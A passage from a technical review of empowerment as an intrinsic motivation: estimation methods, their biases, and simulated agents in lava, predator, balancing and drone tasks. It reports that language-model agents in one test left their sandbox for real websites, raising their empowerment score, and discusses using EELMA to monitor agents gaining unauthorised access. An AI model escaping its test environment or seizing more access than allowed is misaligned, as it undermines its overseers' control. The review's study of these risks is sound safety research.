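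Sampling error did the most harm in states that left little room for a wrong action. In one test, a simulated bicycle started upright but tipping at 20 degrees per second. The empowerment controller saved it when it tipped to one side but let it fall when it tipped to the other, although the two cases are mirror images. With more samples, the controller saved it in both cases. Both starts were close to the point beyond which no controller could keep the bicycle up.

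The methods so far assume a known model. Jung and colleagues also let the agent learn the model with Gaussian-process regression, which fits a smooth function to the observed transitions and estimates the uncertainty between them. To predict several steps ahead, they feed the average prediction for each step into the next and ignore its uncertainty. They acknowledge that this tends to understate the noise in the final state. Understating the noise raises the computed capacity, so the shortcut tends to overestimate the agent's control, though they consider the error negligible over their short horizons.

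Jung and colleagues make a second choice that matters more for traps. To encourage exploration, they raise the score of a next state in proportion to the model's uncertainty about it. At maximum uncertainty, the score equals the highest empowerment any state could have (log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits, in their pendulum task). An unexplored pit would then score higher than every familiar state. They tested this on a pendulum that returned to its starting position every 500 steps, so no mistake could be permanent.

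### The world as a Gaussian channel

A third method avoids listing action sequences altogether. It assumes that small changes in the actions cause proportional changes in the final state:

$$s' = \bar{s}' + F a + \text{noise}$$

Here a is the whole action sequence, written as one list of numbers, and s̄′ is where the agent ends up if it does nothing. The matrix F holds the sensitivity of each part of the final state to each action. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, information theory gives the capacity exactly:

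$$C = \max_{\sum_i p_i \le P} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \log_2\left(1 + \sigma_i^2\, p_i\right)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of F, which measure how strongly the actions can move the final state in each independent direction. P limits the total strength of the actions, and pᵢ is the share for direction i. Without a limit, the agent could make any noise negligible by acting more forcefully, and the capacity would be infinite.

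A procedure called water-filling finds the best shares. For two directions with σ² equal to 4 and 1, it works like pouring an amount P of water into a vessel whose floor is at height 1/σ² under each direction, so at 0.25 and 1. With P = 1, the water is 0.875 deep over the first direction and 0.125 deep over the second, and the capacity is 1.17 bits. With P = 0.5, the capacity is 0.79 bits and all the water stays over the first direction, so a weak agent does best to use only the direction it controls most.

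Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, obtain the matrix F by differentiating known equations of motion. A longer horizon only adds columns to F, so computation time no longer grows exponentially with the horizon, and they find the calculation straightforward for up to a few hundred dimensions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) multiplies F by a second matrix that keeps only the parts of the state the agent is meant to control. The designer's choice of what the sensors leave out is then explicit, but it can still be wrong.

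F is limited as a safety measure because it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one path, the one the agent follows if it does nothing. A drone hovering one metre from a wall has the same F as a drone ten metres away, because tiny changes in its actions don't bring it to the wall. Conversely, the method can rate a car rolling towards a cliff as trapped even though its brakes work, because doing nothing takes the car over the edge and tiny changes in its actions don't affect the resulting wreck.

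*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can reduce the second error. It calculates F along the agent's planned path and adjusts the plan to raise the result, so the car's plan could include braking. The controller tests many candidate plans in a simulator and needs only first derivatives of the dynamics, whereas earlier controllers needed second derivatives. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the older estimate fluctuated wildly and fell to a low value, while the new one stayed smooth.

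The method still assumes a linear channel with Gaussian noise. Chung and colleagues also report that it needs many simulated runs and is very sensitive to the horizon. They found that a longer horizon doesn't always work better, so a designer can't simply extend it to be safe.

In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) learn the channel from experience, without equations of motion. One neural network compresses the observation into a short list of numbers, and a second compresses the action sequence. A third takes the compressed observation and outputs a matrix G. Training adjusts all three so that G times the compressed actions predicts the compressed final observation, and so that decoders can recover the original observations and actions. Water-filling on G then gives the empowerment. Because the training data contain actions of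 ordinary size, G can reflect a wall within reach that a derivative would miss.

Zhao and colleagues estimated empowerment from pairs of 64-by-64-pixel images of a pendulum, and their estimates came close to the values they calculated from the pendulum's equations. Their estimates also varied less between training runs than those of the earlier methods they tested. But they calculated the reference values with the same linear Gaussian approximation that their method uses, so the comparison favours their method and can't reveal errors caused by the approximation.

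Compression may also leave out small objects, because the network is trained to reconstruct the whole image accurately and an object that covers only a few pixels has little effect on that accuracy. If the network leaves out the glass at the edge of the table, the empowerment estimate won't reflect the loss of the glass.

### Guessing the action from its result

A fourth approach starts from the fact that mutual information is symmetrical. Instead of asking how well the actions predict the final state, one can ask how well the final state reveals the actions:

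$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

The first term is easy, because the agent knows how it picks its actions. The second depends on p(a | s′, s), the probability that the agent took the actions a given where it started and where it ended up. Nobody knows this distribution in a complicated world, so one trains a neural network q(a | s′, s), called a decoder, to approximate it. On average, the true distribution assigns a higher log-probability to the actual actions than any other distribution can. Replacing it with q can therefore only lower the result:

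$$I(A; S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a \mid s', s)\right]$$

This is the variational lower bound. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and q, which measures how much they differ and is zero when the decoder is perfect. Belikov describes a second gap, because the right-hand side is at most the information that the agent's current way of acting produces, and that information is at most the agent's empowerment.

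In the light example, the estimate depends heavily on the decoder. Suppose the agent uses the best mix, waiting 60% of the time and pressing 40%. If the light is on, the agent must have pressed. If it is off, there is a 75% chance that the agent waited. A decoder that assigns these probabilities gives the full 0.322 bits. One that is right when the light is on but assigns 50% to each action when it is off gives 0.17 bits. One that overconfidently assigns 99% to waiting when the light is off gives −0.37 bits, although true mutual information is never negative.

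Mohamed and Rezende built a method on this bound that works directly from images. In each round of training, the agent looks at the current image, draws a whole sequence of actions, carries it out and looks at the result. The program then makes three updates:

1. It trains the decoder to give the actual sequence a higher probability, given the images before and after.
2. It trains a second network, which proposes sequences, to favour those that the decoder can recognise from their results. Alongside it, the program trains a single output that estimates the empowerment of the starting state.
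3. It adjusts the network that processes the images so that it serves both.

Alternating between the first two updates is equivalent to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm when the distributions are exact and the setting is suitable. The neural networks replace the algorithm's tables, so the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of actions and the horizon.

However, the empowerment estimate comes from a regression, which can be too high or too low. The estimate the agent acts on may therefore exceed the true value, even though the method started from a lower bound.

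Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact Blahut–Arimoto values in static worlds of at most 400 states. Both peaked in the same places, such as the centre of a cross-shaped room. In a world of two rooms, the fit had an R² of 0.90, and the estimates were on average about 0.12 bits too low. The agreement is good, but these worlds had no traps. Mohamed and Rezende also tested worlds with flowing lava and a predator, which are more relevant to safety, but there they could judge the estimates only by how the agent behaved.

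Some variants that need less computation measure something other than empowerment. One estimates the information in each action separately and adds up the results. In Belikov's counterexample, the agent sees nothing after its first action, and after the second it sees only whether the two were different. If the agent doesn't remember its first action, each action on its own carries no information about what it sees next, but together they carry 1 bit. An estimator that adds up single steps could therefore miss an escape that takes two coordinated moves.

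Another variant trains a network to distinguish real combinations of state, action and next state from combinations whose next state has been replaced at random. Belikov points out that if the replacements come from anywhere in the environment, the network measures how well the state and action together predict the next state. A place then scores well just for being predictable. Suppose 1% of the training data come from the bottom of a pit. Knowing that the agent is in the pit is enough to predict its next state perfectly, so the pit, which the agent should avoid, scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, even though its empowerment is zero.

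### Volumes instead of bits

Every method for continuous worlds so far has needed noise, because without it empowerment is infinite wherever the agent has any control. The formula subtracts the entropy of the result given the action, which is minus infinity when there is no noise.

*C-STEP* derives its alternative, the volume of the reachable set, by adding a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε, the same in every state. For a single coordinate, and as long as ε is small compared with the range the agent can reach, the capacity is approximately

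$$\max_{p(a)} h(S' \mid s) - \log_2\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\right)$$

where h is entropy for continuous quantities. The second term is the same everywhere, so it has no effect on which state ranks highest and can be dropped. The first term is largest when the agent spreads its final states evenly over everything it can reach, and the entropy of an even spread is the logarithm of the volume. *C-STEP* counts only paths without collisions, which gives

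$$\mathcal{E}_T(x) = \log \lambda\left(\mathcal{R}_{T,\text{free}}(x)\right)$$

where R is the set of states the agent can reach in time T without hitting anything and λ is its volume.

If an agent can move a slider over a range of one metre and ε is 1 centimetre, its empowerment is about 4.6 bits. Halving ε adds 1 bit at every position. The volume form removes the arbitrary choice of ε, but its value depends on the unit of measurement. An area of 2 square metres gives 1 bit, while the same area in square centimetres gives 14.3 bits. Changing the unit doesn't affect differences between states, but it matters when a designer multiplies the measure by a task reward, as *C-STEP* does.

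The volume form also treats traps differently from ordinary empowerment. On the grid, an agent beside a pit counted the pit as one more place it could reach, but the volume form excludes crash sites. If every path ends in a crash, the volume is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. An agent that averaged this logarithm over possible outcomes would refuse any risk of such a state, whereas the agent in the earlier example accepted a 20% chance of the pit. *C-STEP*'s theory covers only deterministic worlds, so it doesn't address such risks.

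To estimate the volume, the program simulates random control inputs (150 in the drone experiments) and records where each path ends and whether it hit anything. It draws the smallest convex shape around the safe end points, groups the crash sites into clusters and draws a convex shape around each cluster. It then subtracts the volume of the crash shapes from the volume of the safe shape and takes the logarithm of the result. The estimate automatically accounts for the agent's speed, because a fast drone can't turn in time and more of its simulated paths end in the wall.

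The volume estimate can be too small, because random inputs rarely reach the extremes of what the agent can do, or too large, because a convex shape fills in gaps. If the safe end points lie on both sides of a pillar, for example, the shape around them includes the pillar, and only simulated crashes can remove it. A thin obstacle that few of the 150 paths hit may hardly affect the estimate. *C-STEP* does not analyse the size of these errors.

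*C-STEP* recommends setting the horizon to the time the robot needs to stop from full speed. This is sensible for avoiding walls, since a robot that looks this far ahead can still brake, but it is too short to detect a slower trap, such as a battery running down.

### A low estimate in a safe place

A true lower bound on empowerment can't overrate a dead end, because the bound is zero or less wherever empowerment is zero. It can still underestimate empowerment in states where the agent does have options.

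The agent has to compare states, but lower bounds on empowerment may not preserve their order. Suppose a hall has 4 bits of empowerment and a cell with one working switch has 1 bit. If the decoder used for the estimate has trained mostly in the cell, the estimate may be the full 1 bit for the cell but only half a bit for the hall, and the agent then prefers the cell. This error can persist, because an agent that avoids the hall collects no data there to improve the decoder.

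Zhao and colleagues found an error of this kind. Mohamed and Rezende's method, working from images of the pendulum, failed to give the upright position a high value, although the agent has the most influence there. Following such an estimate would not lead a controller to keep the pendulum upright.

More data helps, but there is a limit to what data alone can establish. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound that is correct with 99% probability, whatever the underlying distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a method will almost always return a value of at most

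$$2\ln N + 5$$

in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

The reason is a version of the birthday paradox. Suppose N samples contain no repeats. The source might have infinitely many possible outcomes, or only a few times N², because even then repeats are rare. The samples look the same in both cases, so a lower bound that has to be correct in both can't exceed the logarithm of the smaller number, which is roughly 2 ln N plus a constant.

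Certifying 50 bits therefore takes at least 2.8 million samples, and 100 bits takes about 90 trillion. Each additional 10 bits multiplies the number of samples needed by 32. Empowerment is defined separately for each state, so without assumptions about how states resemble one another, the agent would need that many samples from every state. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof behind MINE, a popular neural estimator whose inventors had concluded that far fewer samples were enough.

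How much this limit matters depends on the trap. A pit with 0 bits of empowerment and open ground with 6 are both well below the limit, so a method can tell them apart. But it can miss a loss that leaves the agent with many options. If an accident reduces a factory robot's empowerment from 100 bits to 90, a method that can certify only 50 can't detect the loss.

The limit applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. Water-filling avoids it by assuming a Gaussian channel, and Blahut–Arimoto avoids it by starting from known probabilities. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This can give realistic values for large amounts of information, but the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound, so it could be too high or too low.

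### Estimates for language-model agents

The grids and pendulums above have states that a few numbers or a small image can describe. A language model agent may instead browse websites or call software tools, and everything it observes is text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents EELMA, a method for this setting.

EELMA converts observations and actions into lists of numbers with a pretrained text model. It then trains a network on a matching game: given the current observation and action, pick the observation that really followed from a line-up that also contains observations from other runs. A second score plays the same game without seeing the action. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores for the true future:

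$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{score}(o, a;\, o_*) - \text{score}(o;\, o_*)\right]$$

Here o is the current observation, a the action and o* an observation a random number of steps later.

The subtraction corrects the error that Belikov describes. In the pit, the future is equally easy to pick out with or without the action, so both scores are high and their difference is zero.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA in text versions of a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation with those values of between 0.80 and 0.94. When the same state was described in different wordings, EELMA's typical errors were 0.05 bits on the grid and 0.13 on the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for a method that counts distinct observations. EELMA also correctly gave a very low score to a grid agent shut in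 between immovable boxes.

In the most safety-relevant test, the agent had to find an administrator's username and password on a website and log in. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. EELMA received no information that logging in was important. It could therefore help someone monitor an agent for moments when it gains more access than it should, which is a much more modest use of empowerment than giving it to the agent as a goal.

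The negative value is a sign of bias. Each of the two matching games gives a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between these lower bounds is not a bound on the difference between the mutual informations. Song and colleagues expect the bias to vanish as the line-ups grow without limit, but say that some can remain in real training.

EELMA also measures effective empowerment, the influence that the agent's own behaviour exerts, while the argument about traps concerns what the agent could do. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, the grid agent's score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the grid and its exits were unchanged. A low score can therefore mean either that the agent is trapped or that it is acting poorly.

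High scores can also mislead. On a customer-service test, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented many different invalid tool calls, each of which produced its own error message. As with the keypad in the locked cell, the feedback was varied and predictable but achieved nothing. In another test, 40% of one model's runs left the test environment and went onto real websites, which raised its score. That increase might be a useful warning when the score is used for monitoring, but using the score as a reward would encourage the agent to leave.

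The agents in these tests used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Stronger models may make fewer invalid calls, but the estimator would still count the ones they make.

### Traps that are missing from the data

None of these methods can detect a trap if nothing the agent knows indicates it. As in Kosoy's example with the two actions swapped, the agent's data are the same whether or not an unopened door leads to a pit. Every estimate the agent calculates from those data is therefore the same too, and taking more samples of the floor in front of the door doesn't change that.

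The estimated empowerment of places the agent hasn't visited depends on how the method fills gaps in its data. Zhao and colleagues' networks and Mohamed and Rezende's decoder extrapolate from visited places, so a pit behind a familiar-looking door may score like an ordinary room. Jung and colleagues' exploration bonus gives the pit nearly the maximum score. A cautious designer could instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty, but this would keep the agent away from every unvisited place, including any it needed for its job, as well as the pit.

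The variational method has a particular difficulty because it learns the value of a state from what happens when the agent acts there. To learn that the pit has zero empowerment, the agent has to fall in and try to move. This does little harm in Mohamed and Rezende's experiments, where the lava and the predator send the agent back to a new start, but a robot that falls down a real stairwell can't start over.

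The recent methods don't solve this problem. Chung and colleagues' controller and *C-STEP* look ahead in a simulator, so they can foresee a trap without entering it, but only if the simulator includes the trap. EELMA needs recorded runs of the agent, including runs in which things go wrong. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* calculates with the agent's uncertainty about what it can't see, which would let it take a suspected pit into account, but the suspicion has to come from outside the calculation.

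## Simulated agents that maximise empowerment and nothing else

In a simulation, researchers can avoid the problem of unseen traps by writing the danger into the agent's model or by letting the agent run into it repeatedly without real damage. If they also leave out the task reward, any self-protection must come from empowerment and from how they modelled the world.

Most of the evidence comes from four older studies. Salge and colleagues (2014) put agents in a world of movable blocks, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) studied agents that faced lava and a predator, and Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained agents to balance. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) compared empowerment with an alternative drive.

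| Study | Worlds | Horizon | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salge and colleagues | Block worlds, some with lava | 15 steps | Greedily |
| Mohamed and Rezende | Lava maze, brick corridor, predator | 5 steps | Greedily |
| Zhao and colleagues | Pendulum, cart-pole, one-legged hopper | 64 steps for the hopper | By adding up empowerment over time |
| Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues | Four-room grid, cart-pole | 5 steps; 3 actions of 10 steps each | Greedily |

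The greedy agents look several steps ahead only to work out how many options each possible next state offers, not to plan a route.

### Lava, bricks and a predator

In Mohamed and Rezende's maze, lava flows from a source at the bottom and eventually fills the corridors. The agent sees only an image of the maze. It can stay put, move in four directions or lay a brick in any of them, and it can survive only by walling off the entrance to a corridor. The agent chooses its actions greedily, using variational estimates of its empowerment. It enters a corridor and blocks the entrance behind it. In another test, it starts in a corridor with lava flowing towards it and builds a wall in time.

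Suppose there are six cells behind the wall. With the wall in place, the agent can reach all six within five steps, so its empowerment is at least log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Without the wall, the lava would kill it within five steps whatever it did, so its empowerment would be close to zero. Laying the brick is therefore the best next action, although the program does not represent danger separately.

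In the predator test, the agent and its predator are balls rolling on a surface with friction, and the predator chases the agent. The agent receives the position, velocity and angular momentum of both balls instead of images, and it can push itself in any direction. Its empowerment was highest away from the predator, and it learned to flee.

When the predator catches this agent, the simulator moves it to a random place, where it can carry on as before. The threat of capture still lowers its empowerment, because the agent can't choose where it will reappear. Suppose it could reach eight different places within its horizon, which gives 3 bits. If the predator would catch it on the way to four of them, those four choices would all lead to the same random relocation, leaving at most five distinguishable outcomes, or 2.32 bits. If the predator would catch it on the way to all eight, its empowerment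 would be zero.

This protection fails just before capture if the reset counts as an ordinary step. A cornered agent has almost no empowerment, while one that has just reappeared elsewhere probably has plenty, so under the greedy rule the cornered agent rolls into the predator. Mohamed and Rezende don't report this happening, but a designer who trains an agent with resets should expect it to use crashes to escape states with few options. The agent would have no such incentive if death were permanent.

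The same drive makes an agent collect objects that let it reach more states. In a world of two rooms separated by a locked door, Mohamed and Rezende found that empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door.

### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

Salge and colleagues modelled their world on the computer game Minecraft, as a three-dimensional grid whose cells are empty or filled with earth. The agent has twelve actions, which let it move, take or place a block on any side, destroy the block it is carrying or do nothing. It has an exact model of the world, but there are about 15 quadrillion possible 15-step action sequences, too many to simulate. For each action it considers, it therefore simulates 1,000 random sequences and counts the different positions where they end.

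In the first experiment, the researchers put three kinds of agent in identical worlds, each three cells wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the bottom five layers. After 1,000 turns the worlds looked quite different:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build a staircase to the upper levels.
- A flying agent dug down and destroyed the blocks, because earth only got in its way.
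- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was.

The climbing and flying agents each produced a world that gave their own kind more empowerment than the other kind.

The third agent did avoid an irreversible step, staying put because it couldn't have climbed back out of a hole. But its empowerment was high partly because it could dig down. Like the agent in the doorway between the small room and the large one, it kept a one-way option open and never used it. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed alternative, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only the states from which the agent could get back to where it started.

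The second experiment added a stream of lava that divided the world in two. An agent next to lava dies, and from then on its commands to move have no effect. This rule builds in the assumption from the 2005 footnote. The agents usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed to the larger side. They never touched the lava. Choosing greedily was enough to build the bridge because each step towards it, starting with picking up the block, gave the agent more options.

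In the third experiment, lava spread from the far corner every five turns. At first the lava barely affected the agents' behaviour, and they moved to the middle, where they could reach an estimated 55 to 65 positions. From about turn 10 the lava reduced that number, and as the loss grew the agents responded in one of three ways. Most often, an agent put down a block and stood on it as an island. Others dug a cave and sealed the entrance above them, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. The agents in caves had very low empowerment just after going underground, but they dug more room and ended up with more options than the agents on islands. Sometimes they could have removed a piece of the ceiling, which would have let the lava in, but that action had an estimated empowerment of zero and they didn't take it.

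None of the agents died in about 50 trials. This is encouraging, but even with a true death rate of nearly 6%, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no deaths in 50 trials. The agents also had a perfect model of their world, which had no randomness.

An agent that samples action sequences at random may not notice when a narrow exit closes. If only one sequence in 10,000 leads through the exit, 1,000 samples have about a 10% chance of finding it. Salge and colleagues see an advantage in the same effect, because a nearby danger blocks many sequences at once, which makes the agent react to it before it reacts to a distant one.

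They also concede that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent with a large penalty for touching lava would probably avoid it too. But they are impressed that the empowered agent also digs caves and builds bridges without a separate reward for each. A designer who only wanted the agent to survive might not want this extra behaviour. The flying agent was in no danger, but it cleared away the ground so that it could move more freely.

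### Balancing

Zhao and colleagues used empowerment as the only reward for a motor-driven pendulum. As in the 2008 pole example, empowerment is highest when the pendulum is upright. An agent that saw only images swung the pendulum up from the bottom and held it at the top.

They also compared empowerment with two rewards designed for balancing a pole on a cart. One penalised the square of the pole's angle from upright, and the other was given only when the pole was within 18 degrees of upright. The empowered agent eventually performed about as well as the agents trained on these rewards, and it learned about as fast as the one with the squared penalty. Their simulated one-legged hopper, which also maximised empowerment, stayed standing for a whole 200-step episode, while a hopper that acted at random fell over.

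These results depended on the estimator. Two earlier variational methods kept a ball near the middle of a box, where it had the most room to move, but did not reliably balance the pendulum. Learning also took many steps. In Zhao and colleagues' pendulum runs, the empowerment estimate settled after about 200,000 and the policy after about a million.

Whether balancing counts as avoiding a trap depends on the machine. A fallen hopper may be unable to get up, but the hanging pendulum isn't trapped, since the agent swung it up from there. The swing-up gave the agent more control, but it didn't avoid an irreversible state.

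Balancing tasks also make empowerment look better than it is, because the position with the most control happens to be the one the designer wants. A crane that carries its load on a stiff rod below a trolley is mechanically a cart-pole with the pole hanging down. If its motor were strong enough, an empowerment maximiser would swing the load up and balance it above the trolley.

The upright position also depends most on a working controller. If the motor fails, an upright pendulum falls, while a hanging one stays where it is. Engineers usually want a machine to be safe when its controls stop working, but empowerment measures only what the agent can do while the controls work.

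### Having options and using them

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared empowered agents with agents that follow what they call the maximum occupancy principle. These agents maximise the variety of the paths they take. In the simplest version, the reward at each step is the entropy of the agent's own choice of action, and the agent adds these rewards up over time:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, H(A_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

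A path-occupancy agent that chooses among nine actions with equal probability gets log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, per step. Once it dies, it can do only one thing, so it gets nothing. Path occupancy and empowerment therefore both give an agent a reason to stay alive, but only path occupancy requires it to use its options as well as have them.

The first test was a grid of four rooms with food in a corner of each. Every step cost one unit of energy, and an agent without energy couldn't move. The path-occupancy agent stored up energy and eventually visited all four rooms. The empowered agent started in the middle of a room with 30 units of energy. It preferred the middle, from which it could reach many places, and went to the food when its energy ran low. It kept moving between the two and visited little else.

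The empowered agent ate without being rewarded for it, which is a simple kind of self-preservation. This worked because the food was close. If the food had been ten steps from the agent's favourite spot, it would have been outside the five-step horizon. Running low would have reduced the agent's empowerment only once it had fewer than five units left, too few to reach the food.

On the cart-pole, an agent died if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The empowered agent looked ahead 0.6 seconds and continually corrected the pole to keep it close to upright. Its movements were highly predictable and varied only because of errors in the empowerment estimate. The path-occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side in a way that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing.

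The empowered agent's narrow range of behaviour, which they count as a drawback, looks more like a merit for safety. They describe the path-occupancy agent as somewhat risky because it took the cart close to the ends of the track. Another version of that agent, which is also rewarded for unpredictable results, spent more time on a half of the track where its motor commands sometimes failed, which could shorten its life considerably. An empowered agent prefers predictable results. However, the comparison with empowerment covered how widely the agents moved and did not include survival times for the empowered ones.

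Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained a cart-pole agent on a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, and it followed paths similar to those of the agent that maximised empowerment. Empowerment may therefore add little when the designer can already specify what counts as death.

### Settling down

The empowered cart-pole agent settled near a single position, and the grid agent alternated between two. In Salge and colleagues' simulations, the climbing agent in a typical run also mostly stayed at the top of its staircase after about turn 700, and some of the agents that escaped the lava stood on a one-block island and did nothing.

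An agent that maximises only empowerment settles in one state because staying there doesn't use up its empowerment. Once it reaches the best state it can find, it has no reason to move until that state gets worse or another gets better. An agent that adds up empowerment over time also settles once it reaches the state with the highest long-run total.

An idle agent breaks few things, but it can still be in the wrong place. A delivery robot that only maximises empowerment might stop in the middle of a crossroads because it can go in the most directions from there.

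Even an agent that keeps moving may not get far. In a research agenda from September 2026, Belikov points out that an agent rewarded for its influence over the next state may stay in a small area that has many states to switch between. The argument rests on an identity:

$$H(S') = H(S' \mid S) + I(S';S)$$

The left-hand side measures the variety of states the agent visits. The first term on the right measures the variety of states that can come next from the agent's current state, and in a world without chance only this term counts towards the reward. On a grid whose opposite edges join up, for example, the agent can always move in four directions. If it picks among them at random, the next state has 2 bits of entropy whether the grid has 16 cells or a million. The entropy of the states it visits in the long run is 4 bits on the small grid and almost 20 on the large one, but the agent gets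 no reward for the difference.

Belikov proposes using a predator–prey world to test whether a limited energy supply, the remedy suggested for the switch and the notebook, also solves this problem. The agent's motor noise rises as its energy falls. The size of the noise is −ln(e/e_max), up to a cap, where e is the energy left and e_max is the most the agent can store. It is zero at full energy, 0.69 at half and, if the cap allows, 2.3 at a tenth. Food restores energy but brings no reward of its own. The proposed tests also include an easily controlled toy and a source of pure noise, to see whether agents get stuck on either.

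There are no results yet, but the four-room grid gives some idea of what to expect. Energy was scarce there too, which made the empowered agent leave its preferred spot, but only to eat and come back. Belikov's version should at least give an agent an earlier warning, because the agent would lose control gradually, whereas in the four-room grid an agent could move just as well with six units of energy as with 30.

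### What the researchers counted

These experiments show that an agent can protect itself without any reward for survival, including by building a wall or a bridge. It is much less clear how often it would fail. Only Salge and colleagues count deaths among empowered agents. Mohamed and Rezende illustrate their lava and predator tests with example runs and videos. Zhao and colleagues report how close the pole stayed to upright and how high the hopper held its body, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report which positions their agents visited.

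None of the empowerment-maximising agents had any other task, so the experiments can't show whether such an agent would be useful. The researchers also did not record damage to anything except the agent.

Empowerment should work in these worlds, because lava and predators take away an agent's options quickly, within or close to its horizon. A harder test would include a trap that offers plenty of options, such as the locked cell with the keypad. The controllable toy in Belikov's proposal comes closest, but an agent that keeps playing with the toy can still walk away from it.

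## Experiments that add empowerment to a task reward

A robot that only maximises empowerment has no reason to deliver a parcel. The simplest way to give it one is to add a task reward and weight the empowerment with a number β:

$$r(s) = r_{\text{task}}(s) + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(s)$$

The weight β sets how much task reward one bit of empowerment is worth to the agent. Researchers have tested this mixture and several variations in simulation, mostly to help agents learn faster. Two papers report experiments on safety, and the agent could come to harm in only one of them.

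### Two tunnels

In *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) trained a ball-shaped agent to reach a goal in a square box divided by a thick wall with two tunnels. The middle tunnel is the shorter route but is narrower than the one on the right. The tunnels are 10 units long and the agent moves at most half a unit in each direction per step, so from the middle of a tunnel it can't get out within its five-step horizon, and its empowerment there is low. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal plus β times its empowerment. It estimates empowerment from images, using a method similar to the one Zhao, Lu and colleagues published a year later. At higher values of β, the trained agent switched to the wider tunnel and took longer to reach the goal.

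So β can change an agent's route, but this doesn't show that the change made the agent safer, because the narrow tunnel wasn't dangerous. A ball that ran into a wall was returned to the wall's surface and lost some progress at most. The short route was therefore the right one, and the detour only made the trip longer. The paper also shows only example paths and doesn't report how often each agent hit a wall.

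A large enough β would stop the ball from ever reaching the goal, because the episode ends there and so does the bonus. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, an agent that waits forever in a place with 5 bits of empowerment collects a total bonus of β × 5 / 0.05, or 100β, while reaching the goal gives a single reward of 1. If β is above 0.01, the agent gets more by waiting and never goes to the goal.

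Suppose the narrow route takes 40 steps, of which the middle 20 are in the tunnel at 3 bits, and the wide route takes 60 steps at 5 bits throughout. The agent then prefers the wide route once β exceeds about 0.0035, so the useful range of β runs from there to 0.01, a factor of less than three. Because the agent receives the bonus at every step, an additive bonus rewards longer routes as well as cautious ones, and about a third of the wide route's empowerment bonus comes from its 20 extra steps.

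### A drone that can crash

In *C-STEP*, a conference paper from March 2026, Daubt and Redder multiply the two rewards instead of adding them:

$$r(x) = r_d(x)\,\log\big(c\,\lambda(x)\big)$$

Here r_d is the navigation reward, e^(−distance to the target), so it is 1 at the target and 0.05 at a distance of 3. λ is the volume the agent can reach within a fixed time without hitting anything, and c is a number the designer picks. Because of the multiplication, a roomy place far from the target earns little reward, which removes most of the incentive to stay there.

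The number c does the job of β. The logarithm splits into log c + log λ, so a large c adds a plain task reward that doesn't depend on the agent's options. Suppose a drone can reach a volume of 4 in the open and 1.5 in a corridor. The task reward is then multiplied by these factors:

| c | Open space | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.69 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.29 |

With c = 10, the corridor reduces the drone's reward by about a quarter. With c = 0.5, the drone receives a penalty for being there. The factor is negative wherever the volume is below 1/c, so with a smaller c the drone needs more room to keep it positive. *C-STEP* incorrectly gives this threshold as c. Switching from metres to centimetres only multiplies λ by a constant, so adjusting c can compensate for the change of units.

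The program estimates λ from 150 simulated flights of one second each, which it uses only during training. The trained drone navigates using its velocity, its distance from the target and a laser scan of its surroundings.

Daubt and Redder first tried the reward on a ball in a maze with a short, narrow path and a long, wide one. Here a collision ends the episode. The ordinary agent took the narrow path and collided more often, while the empowered one went the long way round. They then had a simulated drone fly past an obstacle whose width and position changed every time, and tested each trained agent on 100 maps:

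| Agent | Success rate | Time to clear the obstacle | Reduction in time spent within 0.3 m of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empowerment | 82% | 6.56 s | – |
| c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s | 19% |
| c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s | 43% |
| c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s | 53% |

The most cautious setting cut failures from 18 to 1 but took 16% longer. The agents with c = 1 and c = 0.5 spent 73% and 86% less time, respectively, within 0.1 m of an obstacle.

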